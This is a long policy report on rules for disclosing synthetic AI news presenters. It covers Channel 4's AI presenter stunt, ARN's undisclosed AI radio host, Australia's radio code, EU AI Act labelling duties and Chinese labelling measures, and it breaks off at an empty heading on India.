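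The British broadcaster Channel 4 deliberately waited until the end of a programme to tell viewers that its presenter was AI-generated. The programme, an hour-long edition of the current affairs series Dispatches, aired at 8 p.m. on Monday 20 October 2025 and showed humans competing with AI at tasks in medicine, law, fashion and music. The presenter, named as Aisha Gaban in The Independent's *Channel 4’s Dispatches claims to be the first to use AI presenter*, narrated the film and appeared to report from several locations. In the closing moments she listed workers who might lose their jobs to AI, ending with "TV presenters like me", and then told viewers that she wasn't real and had never been on location.

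Channel 4 said in its press release that Seraphinne Vallora, an AI fashion brand, generated the presenter from prompts for the production company Kalel, without filming anyone. It called the film a "stunt" meant to show how convincing AI has become and how fast it is developing. Louisa Compton, the head of news and current affairs, said it was a reminder of "how easy it is to hoodwink audiences", and that Channel 4 would not make a habit of it. Kalel's chief executive, Nick Parnes, said AI presenters were becoming more economical every week, which was good for the film "but maybe not so good for people's careers".

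Channel 4 also maintains that the film "complies fully" with its AI guidelines. The principles that Channel 4 (2025) published that May include a promise to "keep people informed of how we use AI" but don't specify when, so the claim is literally true. But if a disclosure in the last minutes of an hour-long film counts as keeping people informed, the promise rules out very little except never telling them.

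Viewers compared the twist to the dystopian drama Black Mirror, according to TechRadar's *Channel 4 makes history with Britain’s first AI TV presenter*. Mediaite's *Documentary Journalist Warns AI ‘Will Take’ People’s Jobs with Shocking Reveal* describes a shocked audience debating AI and jobs. American outlets covered it too, including TheWrap, in *Surprise! AI News Anchor Hosts UK Channel 4 Special*. Channel 4's release doesn't include an audience figure or a count of how many viewers had guessed the twist.

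### Deceiving viewers to warn them about deception

Journalists sometimes deceive the people they are investigating in the public interest, for example by taking a job in a care home to film how the staff treat residents. They tell the audience about this deception, whereas Dispatches deceived the audience.

Psychology experiments are a closer comparison. Researchers may mislead participants if the question is important, no honest method would answer it, nobody gets hurt, and they tell participants the truth as soon as they can. Dispatches meets the conditions on importance and harm reasonably well. Nothing in Channel 4's account suggests that the presenter's fake identity changed what the film reported about AI and work, and viewers were unlikely to do anything rash because they believed Aisha Gaban was real.

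Channel 4's stunt is harder to defend when compared with honest alternatives. The best argument for it is that being fooled is more persuasive than reading that other people were. But Channel 4 could have announced at the start that somebody in the film did not exist and let viewers look for the fake. That would have been a harder test of the technology, since viewers would have been on their guard, and it would have misled them only about which person was fake.

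The biggest problem is that the explanation came afterwards. Researchers can explain an experiment to participants before they leave the laboratory, but television viewers can switch off before the explanation. Anyone who switched off at 8.40 p.m. and missed the press coverage may still believe that a reporter visited those places. That is a bigger falsehood than a synthetic face behind a news desk, because showing a reporter at a location is a kind of evidence that someone went there to look.

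Without a count of the viewers it fooled, the film was also weak evidence for its own point, and far less informative than the Danish test with the virus video. If suspicion makes people doubt genuine footage too, as the Danish results suggest, Channel 4 may have made its audience slightly warier of its human reporters.

The stunt seems defensible as a one-off, because the deception was the film's subject and everyone who kept watching learned of it within the hour. A second would be hard to defend now that Channel 4 has made its point, so Compton's assurance that it won't become a habit matters more than the claim about the guidelines.

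### Thy

CADA, a Sydney radio station owned by the media company ARN, broadcast four hours of hip-hop every weekday from 11 a.m. under the title "Workdays with Thy". The show had been running for about six months when the Australian Financial Review revealed in April 2025 that the host was AI. Staff had been quietly discussing it for a while, according to the trade site radioinfo.

Thy is a replica presenter based on a real person who works in ARN's finance department. The show used the employee's real name and photograph, and ARN cloned her voice with ElevenLabs software, but she did not present the show. Listeners therefore got accurate information about who Thy was, but also the false impression that she was talking to them. CADA did not mention AI on the show's page.

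ARN replied that, like other broadcasters around the world, it had been "trialling AI audio tools", and that the trial had "reinforced the unique value that personalities bring". In the statement radioinfo quotes, ARN gave no reason for not telling listeners. Australian law did not require it to do so. ElevenLabs does require customers who use its services to power AI agents to disclose this to the people interacting with them, but ARN could argue that a host who only talks between songs is not interacting with anybody.

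It isn't clear who wrote Thy's lines. According to radioinfo, AI generated both the content and the voice. Stephanie Coombes, quoted in Startup Daily, wrote that a person had to write out every sentence by hand and feed it into the software. A person may have pasted in text from a chatbot, which would make both accounts partly right. A label that mentioned only the voice would have left listeners unsure who wrote the lines.

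Coombes also doubted that ARN had saved much. She estimated that a casual presenter would have cost around $35,000 a year for the shift and suspected that the ElevenLabs contract cost about the same. ARN had recently made dozens of people redundant, though, and the staff who remained worried that it would use voice clones more widely. Teresa Lim, vice president of the Australian Association of Voice Actors, objected to the lack of disclosure. As an Asian-Australian presenter, she also objected to the creation of an artificial Asian one.

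A reader's comment under radioinfo's article, citing the Sydney Morning Herald, says the show had 72,000 listeners and that none of them had noticed. WorldDAB's *CADA tops DAB+ listening in Sydney* (2025) reports that CADA as a whole gained 14,000 listeners in Sydney, its second-best result there, in a ratings survey that closed before the story broke. Thy was only part of the schedule, so she may have had nothing to do with the gain. At most, it suggests that an undisclosed synthetic host did not drive young listeners away, which is a reason to want a disclosure rule.

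### Australia's rule for radio

Australian commercial radio stations must now tell listeners when a synthetic voice hosts a regularly scheduled programme or a news broadcast. The rule is in the industry's code of practice, which is the first Australian broadcasting code to deal with AI. Commercial radio's trade body writes the code, and the regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), decides whether to register it. ACMA's *AI disclosure required under new commercial radio rules* (2026) announced the requirement in February, and its *New commercial radio code now in effect* (2026) confirms that the code has been in force since 1 July.

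*CRA welcomes registration of the new Commercial Radio Code of Practice*, from the trade body Commercial Radio & Audio, presents the rule as Australia's first mandatory AI transparency provision for "on-air broadcast content". However, the notice doesn't have to be on air. Dudley-Nicholson, in *Artificial announcers to be outed in radio rule refresh*, explains that a station can put it on its website or social media accounts instead. CADA could have complied by adding a sentence to Thy's page, and a driver who listened to all four hours would not have heard the notice.

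In its comments on the draft code, ACMA (2025) had already objected that stations could correct a factual error on a website, where the people who had heard the error were unlikely to see the correction. It wanted corrections to reach the same or a similar audience. The argument applies equally to disclosing a synthetic host.

The rule also exempts weather and traffic updates, advertisements and streaming. A station would presumably not have to disclose that a voice like Samantha was AI if it read storm advice in a weather update. The streaming gap is growing. According to figures ACMA cited, 31 per cent of Australians aged 25 to 54 listened to radio online in a given week in 2024, up from 15 per cent in 2021. ACMA has no power to register codes for online services. Its chair, Nerida O'Loughlin, has asked stations to extend the safeguards to on-demand streaming voluntarily and warned that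 new regulations may follow if they don't. Simon Kennedy, president of the voice actors' association, thinks the rule is "not close to good enough".

The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) doesn't restrict synthetic hosts. "We're not saying you can't do that," Samantha Yorke, ACMA's chief AI officer, said in a radio interview that ACMA (2026) published. She added that the regulator can act against a station that breaches its code but would rather help stations comply.

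### What newsroom codes allow

Most newsroom codes don't mention synthetic presenters, so one has to work out what their general rules on AI would mean for one.

The BBC has one of the clearest positions. It labels any AI output that people could mistake for real, according to Peter Archer, who runs its generative AI programme (Borchardt, 2025, *Q&A with Peter Archer*). A realistic synthetic newsreader would therefore need a label, and might not be allowed at all, since Archer also said that staff should not use generative AI directly to create news content. However, Broadcast's *Corporation AI leads lift the lid on soon-to-be-published guidance* describes the ban as covering the generation of news stories, and a synthetic voice reading a journalist's script arguably doesn't generate a story. The BBC does use synthetic faces in documentaries to hide interviewees' identities, and it tells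 viewers so directly (Partnership on AI, *How the BBC used face swapping to anonymize interviewees*). Canada's CBC News considered a virtual character for a similar purpose and also concluded that it would have to inform the audience (Partnership on AI, 2024).

News agencies are stricter about pictures than about voices. Alessandra Galloni, Reuters' editor-in-chief, said in March that the agency does not generate "any visuals, video, or pictures from AI" (Tobitt, 2026, *News agency bosses at Reuters and PA explain differing ‘red line’*). That would exclude a synthetic face. But in Brunswick Review's *The Reporter’s Notebook*, Jane Barrett, Reuters' head of AI strategy, describes translating English-language videos and adding a synthetic voice, with experts checking the translation. In a report by Reuters, she promises to tell audiences if anything is "primarily or solely done by AI". A translated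 video that human journalists shot, wrote and checked probably falls short of that threshold, even though the viewer hears only a synthetic voice.

The German agency dpa bans AI-generated photos and videos from its services, but that ban leaves open whether it allows an AI-generated voice on its own. The Associated Press (AP) went further in 2023, ruling out AI-generated photos, video and audio unless they were themselves the subject of a story, according to South China Morning Post's *AI-generated news not publishable under AP guidelines*. AP revised its guidelines in July 2026. MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026) lists the tasks that journalists may now give to AI, including translation and headlines, all subject to a journalist's review, but does not mention voices or presenters. PA Media, which created Ananova when it was the Press Association, now has a "red line"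 against using AI to generate what it sends to customers.

| Organisation | Synthetic face reading news | Synthetic voice reading news | What it promises or has to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | Not mentioned; AI should not directly create news | Not mentioned; AI should not directly create news | AI output that could pass for real |
| Reuters | Excluded | Used on translated videos | Anything done mainly or wholly by AI |
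| AP | Banned in 2023; unclear since the revision | Banned in 2023; unclear since the revision | Not reported |
| dpa | Banned | Not covered by the photo and video rules | Not reported |
| PA Media | AI may not generate wire content | AI may not generate wire content | Not reported |
| Channel 4 | Used once | Used once | AI use, at no set time |
| RTÉ (Ireland) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | AI use in content and services |
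| Australian commercial radio | Does not apply | Allowed | A synthetic host or newsreader, on air or online |

The RTÉ entry comes from the principles that RTÉ (2024), the Irish public broadcaster, adopted.

Professional bodies offer even less detail. The European Broadcasting Union, the association of public-service broadcasters, published Archer's interview, but he was describing the BBC's own policy. He wanted the media industry to develop a common position with the union's help, so presumably there wasn't one in March 2025. Britain's main press regulator, IPSO, applies its existing code to everything its members publish, whatever tools they use, as Steigenberger explains in *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?*. A member newspaper with a synthetic newsreader on its website would therefore have to meet the same accuracy rules as any other. The Society of Professional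 Journalists in the United States is revising its voluntary code for the first time since 2014, partly because of AI, according to ABC News' *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code* (2026).

Columbia Journalism Review reports that most newsrooms with AI policies ban generative AI for writing and for creating images. Those bans do not cover a cloned voice reading copy written by a person. Policies also tend to set out principles without practical guidance and rarely cover how to choose suppliers, according to CNTI (2026), a research centre on news and technology. Leaving out suppliers is a serious omission for synthetic presenters, because the supplier's model determines so much of the performance. In a survey CNTI cites, about 80 per cent of 221 journalists in the Global South said in late 2024 that their newsrooms had no AI policy, though the share has probably fallen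 since.

### Provenance metadata

Captions get lost when people repost clips, but provenance metadata is meant to stay with the file. The main standard for this metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC.

Suppose the regional broadcaster exports its bulletin using software that supports C2PA. The software writes a record, called a manifest, of where the file came from, which tools produced it and whether AI generated any of it. It adds a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the video, and signs the manifest with a secret cryptographic key. Altering the video would produce a different hash. Anybody with the right software can confirm who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. If someone edits the bulletin so that the presenter announces that the bridge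 is open, the new video's hash will not match the one in the manifest.

A manifest attached to a file is a good defence against tampering but a poor way to inform viewers. They see it only if their app or device displays it, and an FM radio signal has no file to attach it to. Platforms often discard metadata when they compress an uploaded video, and filming a screen with a phone creates a new file without the manifest. Most genuine footage has no manifest either, so a missing one is no evidence either way. A watermark hidden in the picture or sound survives compression better, but viewers can't see or hear it.

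Even an intact manifest shows only who signed the file. CADA could have signed every episode of "Workdays with Thy" without disclosing the cloned voice, and the signature would still have been valid.

Metadata is more useful to platforms and other newsrooms. A platform that reads it can add its own visible notice to replace a caption that somebody cropped out, and an editor can check a clip before using it. The avatar's supplier is best placed to build this metadata into every file, while the broadcaster controls what appears on screen. The EU's AI Act divides the duties in much the same way.

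## The labelling duty in the European Union

As the European Commission interprets the law, broadcasters in the European Union have had to label realistic synthetic newsreaders since 2 August 2026, in a way that viewers can see or hear. The rule is in Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which divides disclosure duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name, as Synthesia does with its avatars. A deployer, such as a broadcaster, uses the system professionally and decides what to use it for.

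Three of the duties in Article 50 matter most for an ordinary bulletin:

- The provider must put a machine-readable mark in the audio, images, video and text that its system generates, and make sure that people have a way to detect it.
- The deployer must disclose that a deep fake is artificial.
- The deployer must disclose that AI wrote or altered any text it publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. It is exempt if a person reviewed the text, or an editor controlled it, and somebody holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

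Providers whose systems were already on the market in August had until 2 December to add the marks, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July. Broadcasters had no such grace period, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes. They need not label deep fakes that they generated before August, but a realistic presenter launched years ago would need a label in every new bulletin.

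Under the guidelines, a New York company that streams synthetic anchors on the open internet, as Mirage did, counts as a deployer if it foresees that people in the EU will watch. A broadcaster that merely transmits a programme somebody else made does not, and the Commission only encourages it to leave the maker's label in place. A channel that buys synthetic bulletins from a production company would still be responsible for a missing label if it had a say in using the avatar, because the deployer is whoever decides to use the system and how, even if someone else operates the software.

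### A fictional presenter reads the bulletin

Suppose the regional broadcaster with the story about the bridge is in the EU. Its journalists write and check the script, and a photorealistic synthetic woman who doesn't depict a real person reads it. The broadcaster has to label the video if it is a deep fake. To count as one under the Act, the video must resemble "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and give a false impression of being authentic or truthful. The European Commission divides the definition into four criteria, and the video has to meet all of them.

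Resemblance means a high level of similarity between the video and whatever it simulates. Deployers are supposed to compare the two and look for distinctive features. This makes sense for the copy of Anderson Cooper but is odd for an invented woman. She has no original, so deployers can only compare her with human beings in general, and a photorealistic face meets that test.

The Commission applies the word "existing" to anyone who exists, "can plausibly exist or could have plausibly existed". This covers a synthetic woman reading the news in a studio, so a broadcaster cannot rely on the word to avoid the labelling duty. The word excludes only unrealistic things with no potential to mislead, such as dragons or elephants driving cars. The criterion of "persons" also covers realistic synthetic presenters, since the Commission expressly includes "realistic AI-generated human avatars or personas",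 as well as personal characteristics such as a voice.

The remaining criterion is whether the content falsely appears, in the Act's words, "authentic or truthful". The Commission gives the two words different meanings. Truthfulness is about whether the facts are right, which the journalists have seen to. Authenticity is about whether the content is what it purports to be, including whether real people took part. Even with accurate facts, the bulletin falsely appears authentic, because viewers will think that a real woman read them the news.

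The labelling duty can apply even if the broadcaster did not mean to fool anyone and an alert viewer would have noticed. The Commission considers everyone likely to watch, including children and elderly people, and misleading one such group may be enough. In the Danish experiment with the virus video, 46 per cent of viewers failed to identify a fake made with 2023 software, so few broadcasters with realistic synthetic newsreaders will avoid the duty by arguing that viewers can tell.

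The video therefore needs a label even though journalists reviewed the script, because the exception for human review covers only text. A newspaper can publish an AI-written article without a label if an editor has checked it properly, but a broadcaster whose journalists wrote every word of a script must still label the AI presenter who reads it. The presenter's label lets viewers know that they aren't watching a person, whereas the label on a text warns readers that nobody may have checked it. Audiences assume that labels cover more than they do, so the broadcaster has a good reason to add that its journalists wrote the script, and Article 50 allows this.

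The broadcaster also can't use the lighter rules for "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous" works, whose makers may disclose a deep fake in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The Commission gives news reporting as an example of content these rules don't cover. A programme that is both informative and creative follows the ordinary rules. Channel 4's Dispatches film would probably have broken the ordinary rules if it had aired in the EU this autumn, because Channel 4 waited until the closing moments to tell viewers that the presenter was AI-generated.

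Under Article 50, people must get the information in a "clear and distinguishable" manner, at the latest when they are first exposed to the content. The Commission counts first exposure separately for each person, so someone who tunes in halfway through is first exposed at that point. Where a broadcaster can foresee late viewers, a notice only at the start is not enough, and the broadcaster should repeat it where possible. A label at the start is probably enough for a one-minute clip that always plays from the beginning on the broadcaster's own website, but not for the same clip inside a rolling news channel. Neither the supplier's hidden watermark nor a line in the terms of use counts as disclosure to viewers.

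### Changing the presenter or the script

The result depends much more on who or what appears to be speaking than on who wrote the words. The table applies the Commission's reading to six versions of the bulletin.

| Presenter and script | Label for the presenter | Label for the script |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic fictional presenter, journalists' script | Yes | No |
| Cartoon or robot, journalists' script | Probably not | No |
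| Cloned voices of a podcast's regular presenters, journalists' script | Yes | No |
| Realistic fictional presenter, AI script that nobody reviewed | Yes | Probably not, unless the text also appears in writing |
| Human newsreader, AI script that nobody reviewed | No | Probably not, unless the text also appears in writing |
| Realistic presenter that answers a viewer's questions | Yes, and viewers must know they are talking to an AI | Probably not |

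A cartoon is not a deep fake because nobody will take it for a person. The European Commission gives the example of an advertisement in which mice argue about cheese. DW's robot should not count as a deep fake for the same reason, although a realistic voice can be one by itself. The Commission exempts cloned voices for fictional characters in audiobooks and games, provided that nobody is deceived about who is narrating. Viewers who can see a robot are presumably not deceived, but listeners might be if DW released the soundtrack as a podcast, and the same audio could then need a label.

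The provider must mark even a cartoon presenter, because the duty to add a machine-readable mark applies to synthetic content whether or not it is realistic. A broadcaster that builds its own presenter software, as DW did, may be both provider and deployer.

The podcast is the clearest case because the Commission's examples of deep fakes include AI-generated audio that clones the voices of a newspaper podcast's regular presenters as they discuss the news with a guest. The labelling duty applies even if the presenters agreed to the cloning. Their consent matters under data protection law and under laws that protect a person's image and voice, but it does not inform listeners that the voices are AI-generated. An EU version of "Workdays with Thy" would need an audible notice, and the sentence on a website that satisfies the Australian code would not be enough. The Commission's examples do not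 include a realistic stock voice that belongs to no particular person, but its reading of "existing" would seem to cover that too.

The rules are weakest where a synthetic or human presenter reads an AI script that nobody has checked. The duty to label public-interest text doesn't ban newsrooms from using AI, as the Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Transparency in European News Media* (2026) makes clear, but it is meant to reveal when nobody took responsibility for the result. The European Commission defines text as characters that people can read and audio as sound that people can hear, so a spoken bulletin is audio. On this reading, a human newsreader could read out a chatbot's unchecked account of a council vote without any label.

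It is not certain whether a script read aloud still counts as text. The definitions are in the part of the guidelines about machine-readable marks, and the Commission doesn't discuss scripts read aloud. It accepts audible labels for text, which could suggest that text remains text when spoken, but the more likely reason is accessibility for blind readers. The labelling duty clearly applies if the broadcaster posts the script as an article, and it should apply to a transcript too, but subtitles are harder to classify.

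The gap matters because, as Mirage found, most factual errors enter through the script. An outlet that publishes AI-drafted text can avoid the label only by reviewing it. The Commission requires the review to include at least fact-checking, so a spelling check is not enough. Review by another AI system does not count either. If AI rewrites the text after the editor has approved it, the exception no longer applies. A newsroom that uses AI to shorten approved copy for its website would have to review the shortened version or label it.

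Another part of Article 50 applies to presenters that answer viewers' questions. The provider must design the system so that people know they are dealing with an AI. There is an exception when this is obvious, but the Commission limits it to cases with almost no doubt and doesn't let providers rely on it when children or other vulnerable people may use the system. A realistic newsreader open to the public would not qualify. One prominent notice before the conversation is usually enough, but calling the avatar an "assistant" is too vague. The avatar must also disclose that it is an AI when a viewer asks. A broadcaster that has such a presenter built for it and launches it under its own brand may count as the provider and so take on these duties itself.

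This rule would not apply to Mirage's interviews, because avatars on both sides performed a script and no viewer took part. The interviews would still need the deep fake label.

### Whether an invented person can be an "existing" one

Whether the labelling duty covers fictional presenters depends largely on how the Commission reads the word "existing" in "existing persons". Most people would take the phrase to mean real people. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation.

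The European Commission had published draft guidelines on 8 May, according to its *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* (2026). In June, associations of public and commercial broadcasters objected that the draft had replaced "existing" with "realistic". They also objected that it judged deception by the most easily misled viewer, although Article 50 uses an average person as the standard for chatbots. Their third complaint was that it called for repeated labels, although the Act only fixes the latest moment for disclosure. They feared that audiences would see so many labels that they stopped noticing them, or would come to think of professional media as unreliable.

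The objection about "existing" is strong. If the word covers anyone who could plausibly exist, it adds very little, because the requirement of false appearance already excludes obvious fantasy such as dragons, and courts generally assume that legislators include each word for a reason. The broad reading also has good arguments behind it. The Act refers to "existing persons" in the plural, without adding "identifiable" or "particular", and a photorealistic newsreader resembles existing people as a class. The aims of Article 50 include reducing deception and misinformation as well as impersonation. The narrow reading would also exempt some of the worst fakes, such as a video of an explosion that never happened in a street that doesn't exist.

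The complaint about the easily misled viewer is weaker. The rule on chatbots refers to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", while the definition of a deep fake refers only to "a person". The legislators evidently knew how to specify an average viewer and did not do so in the deep fake definition.

A notice at the start of a live broadcast doesn't satisfy the AI Act for viewers who join late, because they haven't seen it. But viewers who have seen the notice have received the disclosure the Act requires, and nothing in Article 50 requires a permanent caption. Experiments on written news give some support to the fear that labels will reduce trust in the media, though researchers have barely tested this with presenters.

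The associations got a little of what they asked for. The draft covered subjects that "can exist or could have existed", and the European Outdoor Group, a trade body for the outdoor industry, lists the addition of "plausibly" among the main changes in the final text. That may help an advertiser with a fanciful scene, but it makes no difference for synthetic newsreaders, who could plausibly exist. The final guidelines also exempt insignificant changes, such as removing a passer-by from the background. The Commission kept its broad view of the audience and its advice on late viewers. Start Magazine's *AI, here is how the EU watered down the rules on labels* attributes the more cautious wording to pressure from the advertising industry.

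The final version helps multilingual broadcasters by exempting translations of text from the machine-readable mark. Under the draft, according to the law firm Covington, AI translations needed one. Speech in a specific person's cloned voice still needs the mark, so a broadcaster can leave its translated subtitles unmarked but must mark a version dubbed in its presenter's cloned voice.

The question would probably reach the Court of Justice after a national authority fined a broadcaster for an unlabelled fictional presenter. The broadcaster could challenge the fine in a national court, which could ask the Court of Justice what "existing persons" means. The judges might adopt the Commission's reading. They might instead limit the term to real people, living or dead, in which case replicas would need labels and fictional presenters would not. Or they might avoid the issue by finding that the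 video resembles an existing place or event, for example because the set copies the broadcaster's real studio.

Judges are more likely to accept the Commission's reading for a synthetic newsreader than for most other synthetic people. Viewers expect the person reading the news to be real, and Article 50 is supposed to prevent that kind of deception. The large fines make judges less likely to accept the reading, since they are reluctant to punish anyone for breaking a rule whose wording did not clearly cover them.

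Under the narrow reading, broadcasters could avoid the label by replacing a replica of their own presenter with an invented presenter, which would leave viewers knowing less. Broadcasters would also be unsure about accidental likenesses to real people, the problem that led DW to avoid human faces.

### The Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes what a label should look like, which Article 50 does not specify. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it on 10 June. Signing is voluntary for companies. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have accepted the code as an adequate way to show compliance.

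Providers who sign generally have to mark audio and video with both digitally signed metadata and a hidden watermark, because neither is reliable enough alone.

The deployer's label must have the capital letters "AI" as its main visual element. The Commission offers free icons, including one that adds the word "generated" and one that adds "modified". In user tests, the versions with a word were noticeably clearer than those without. Our regional broadcaster's presenter is entirely AI-generated but her script is entirely human, so "AI generated" beside her face would be accurate but likely to mislead viewers about the script. The Code encourages signatories to add a second layer of information that people can open to see what AI changed, but television viewers can't click on a caption, so a few extra words on screen would explain this better.

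The Code's rules on timing differ by medium:

| Medium | What signatories must do | What the Code encourages or allows |
|---|---|---|
| Video, including live video | Show the label at the start, after interruptions such as advertisements and, where possible, at regular intervals | Show it throughout |
| Audio | Play a short spoken disclaimer at the start, then reminders after interruptions and, where appropriate, at regular intervals | Use tones as extra cues |
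| Audio on a device with a screen, such as a car radio | Show a visual label as well as playing the disclaimer | Not specified |

A spoken notice alone is not enough for video. Signatories must also embed the label in the video or display it so that it appears to be part of the video. This is sensible because clips are often reposted elsewhere, although the position the Code suggests, the top right corner, is easy to crop.

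The Code does not define a regular interval for repeating the disclaimer, but it requires stations to repeat it after each advertising break. A commercial radio station with advertisements every quarter of an hour would therefore reach a driver who listens for 20 minutes. A public station without advertisements has to choose its own interval.

Media companies with editorial responsibility get favourable treatment, but mostly for text. If they already follow editorial standards under media law or self-regulation, they can rely on their existing review procedures to publish AI-assisted articles without a label. Other signatories must set up a review policy and publish contact details for whoever is responsible. For deep fakes, media companies must still show labels, but they may use their existing procedures to make sure the labels are in place. *European Commission publishes Code of Practice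 on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026) describes the same division.

By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed, 219 of them the section for deployers, according to the European Commission's (2026) list. The news publishers that signed are mostly Lithuanian and Greek, including Delfi, 15min, Lrytas and the Greek group Alter Ego Media. ERT, RTÉ and DW were not on the list. Synthesia signed the section for providers, while ElevenLabs, whose software cloned Thy's voice, signed neither section. Companies that haven't signed may still be complying, so the list is better evidence of which companies want the legal convenience of signing than of which ones label their AI content.

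In September, the Dutch public broadcaster NPO and the media companies DPG Media, Mediahuis and Talpa agreed on their own joint guidelines for disclosing AI in images, audio and video (van der Ceelen, 2026, *Media groups agree on joint guidelines for AI transparency*). None of the four had signed the Code by mid-November. The two approaches could be combined, because the Code lets signatories agree on common practices for their industry if these are public and consistent with the Code.

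### Supervision and fines

Each member state appoints market surveillance authorities, the kind of body that enforces product rules, to supervise Article 50. The Commission's AI Office supervises some systems directly, mainly those whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model. It would handle a missing label on a newsreader only if that company also deployed the system, so nearly all broadcasters will answer to a national authority. Authorities can act on their own initiative or after a complaint. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may complain, including a viewer who discovers that a newsreader is synthetic. For older AI systems, authorities have been able to act on missing machine-readable marks only since 2 December.

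The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two applies. A broadcasting group with a turnover of €1 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €30 million. A local station with a turnover of €2 million could face one of up to €60,000. Authorities must keep fines proportionate and consider how serious the violation was and whether it was deliberate.

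Signing the Code does not protect a broadcaster from fines, but an authority may reduce a fine if the broadcaster has complied with the Code. Broadcasters that don't sign have to show in other ways that their labels are adequate. The European Commission suggests that they compare their measures with the Code's point by point, and warns that they may get more requests for information. Whether or not it signs, a small station will probably find it easier to follow the Code's labelling rules than to defend an alternative.

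## Labelling rules in China, India, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States

Outside the EU, the same bulletin needs a label in some countries and not in others. If a realistic fictional presenter reads the bridge story from a script that journalists wrote and checked, a broadcaster that posts the clip online in China must label it. In India and South Korea, the duty falls mainly on the company that supplies the software or the platform that hosts the clip. British broadcasters have only a general duty not to mislead, and most American ones have no duty at all.

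### China

China required labels well before the EU did. Its deep synthesis provisions, which took effect in January 2023, regulate online services that use AI to generate or alter text, speech, faces and scenes. If the result could confuse the public, the company providing the service must add a prominent label. Article 17 lists the services most likely to cause confusion, including those that synthesise human voices or generate faces. The face does not have to resemble a real person, so a Chinese broadcaster could not avoid the label by arguing, as European broadcasters do, that its presenter is fictional.

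More detailed measures took effect on 1 September 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued them with the industry ministry, the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China’s AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025). They require a label that viewers can see or hear and a machine-readable mark in the file's metadata, which Inside Privacy's *China releases new labeling requirements for AI generated content* calls explicit and implicit labels respectively.

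A video must carry a visible label in its opening picture and in a suitable place around the player. A mandatory national standard requires the lettering to be at least 5 per cent as high as the picture's shorter side (54 pixels on a 1080p video) and to stay up for at least two seconds. In a one-minute bulletin, the label inside the picture could therefore disappear for the last 58 seconds, and viewers who join late would have only the notice around the player.

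Radio-style audio can carry a spoken notice at the start, middle or end. The standard allows a rhythm of tones instead, short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI", though few listeners will know that.

Under China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, available from AGORA in an unofficial English translation, the avatar's supplier must normally add both labels. The supplier may give the broadcaster a file without the visible label if its user agreement makes the broadcaster responsible for labelling, but the supplier must then keep a log for at least six months. The broadcaster must declare that the video is AI-generated when uploading it to a platform.

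The platform checks the metadata and puts its own notice beside the video. If it finds the hidden mark, it tells viewers that the video is AI-generated. If it has only the uploader's declaration, it tells them that the video may be AI-generated. If it has neither but detects traces of AI, it describes the video as suspected AI content. This is sensible, since a video that the broadcaster forgets to label may still get a label from the platform. The measures also forbid anyone to maliciously remove, alter, forge or hide a label.

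The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) don't exempt content that a person has reviewed, so the journalists' work on the script makes no difference. But the measures apply to internet services, and it isn't clear that they cover a bulletin on an ordinary television channel. The accompanying notice is addressed to regional radio and television bureaus, among others, which suggests that the regulators expect broadcasters to pay attention.

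The deep synthesis provisions also ban using deep synthesis to make or spread fake news, and anyone who republishes news made with it may take it only from state-approved outlets. These news rules restrict who can supply synthetic news but do not require anyone to tell viewers that they are watching it.

A draft from April 2026 would come much closer to a rule for newsreaders. It would require a prominent sign reading "digital human" in the area where the figure appears, for as long as the service runs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China opened consultation on draft Administrative Measures*. Suppliers, users and platforms would all have this duty. Someone who tuned in halfway through a bulletin would see the sign, which the two-second minimum doesn't guarantee.

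English summaries of the draft differ on how it defines a digital human, which determines whether it covers a presenter that only reads a script. *Digital Human Information Services Regulated* (Tang, 2026) lists voice, behaviour, interaction capability and personality as features of a digital human. Digital Watch's *China closes consultation on digital virtual human services* describes a figure that simulates human appearance and "may have" such features. The first definition might exclude a newsreader that can't interact, while the second clearly includes it. The second seems more likely, because the rule would otherwise miss many of the figures that people take for human. Neither definition would cover a cloned radio voice, since it has no appearance.

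The consultation closed on 6 May, and the CAC was still reviewing the comments in the summer. If it adopts the draft, suppliers whose services can influence public opinion, as a news service surely can, would also have to register their algorithms and pass a security assessment.

Two other Chinese rules of 2026 have little bearing on synthetic news presenters. Rules on human-like AI services have applied since 15 July, but only to services that offer continuing emotional interaction, such as companionship. *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社, explains that they exclude services that answer factual questions, so they probably don't cover an interactive newsreader. Since 1 September, AI-made micro-dramas, which are very short serials for phones, have needed a prominent notice in every episode (香港中通社, *中國9月起施行新規*, 2026), which is a clearer instruction than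 China has given newsrooms.

Most of the visible compliance has come from AI companies and platforms. Caixin Global's *China enforces AI content labeling rules to curb misuse* (2025) names DeepSeek, Zhipu AI, Douyin and Xiaohongshu among those that introduced watermarks, disclaimers or detection tools. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that the labelling rules are driving more intense enforcement this year. None of this is evidence of a case against a broadcaster over an unlabelled newsreader.

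### India

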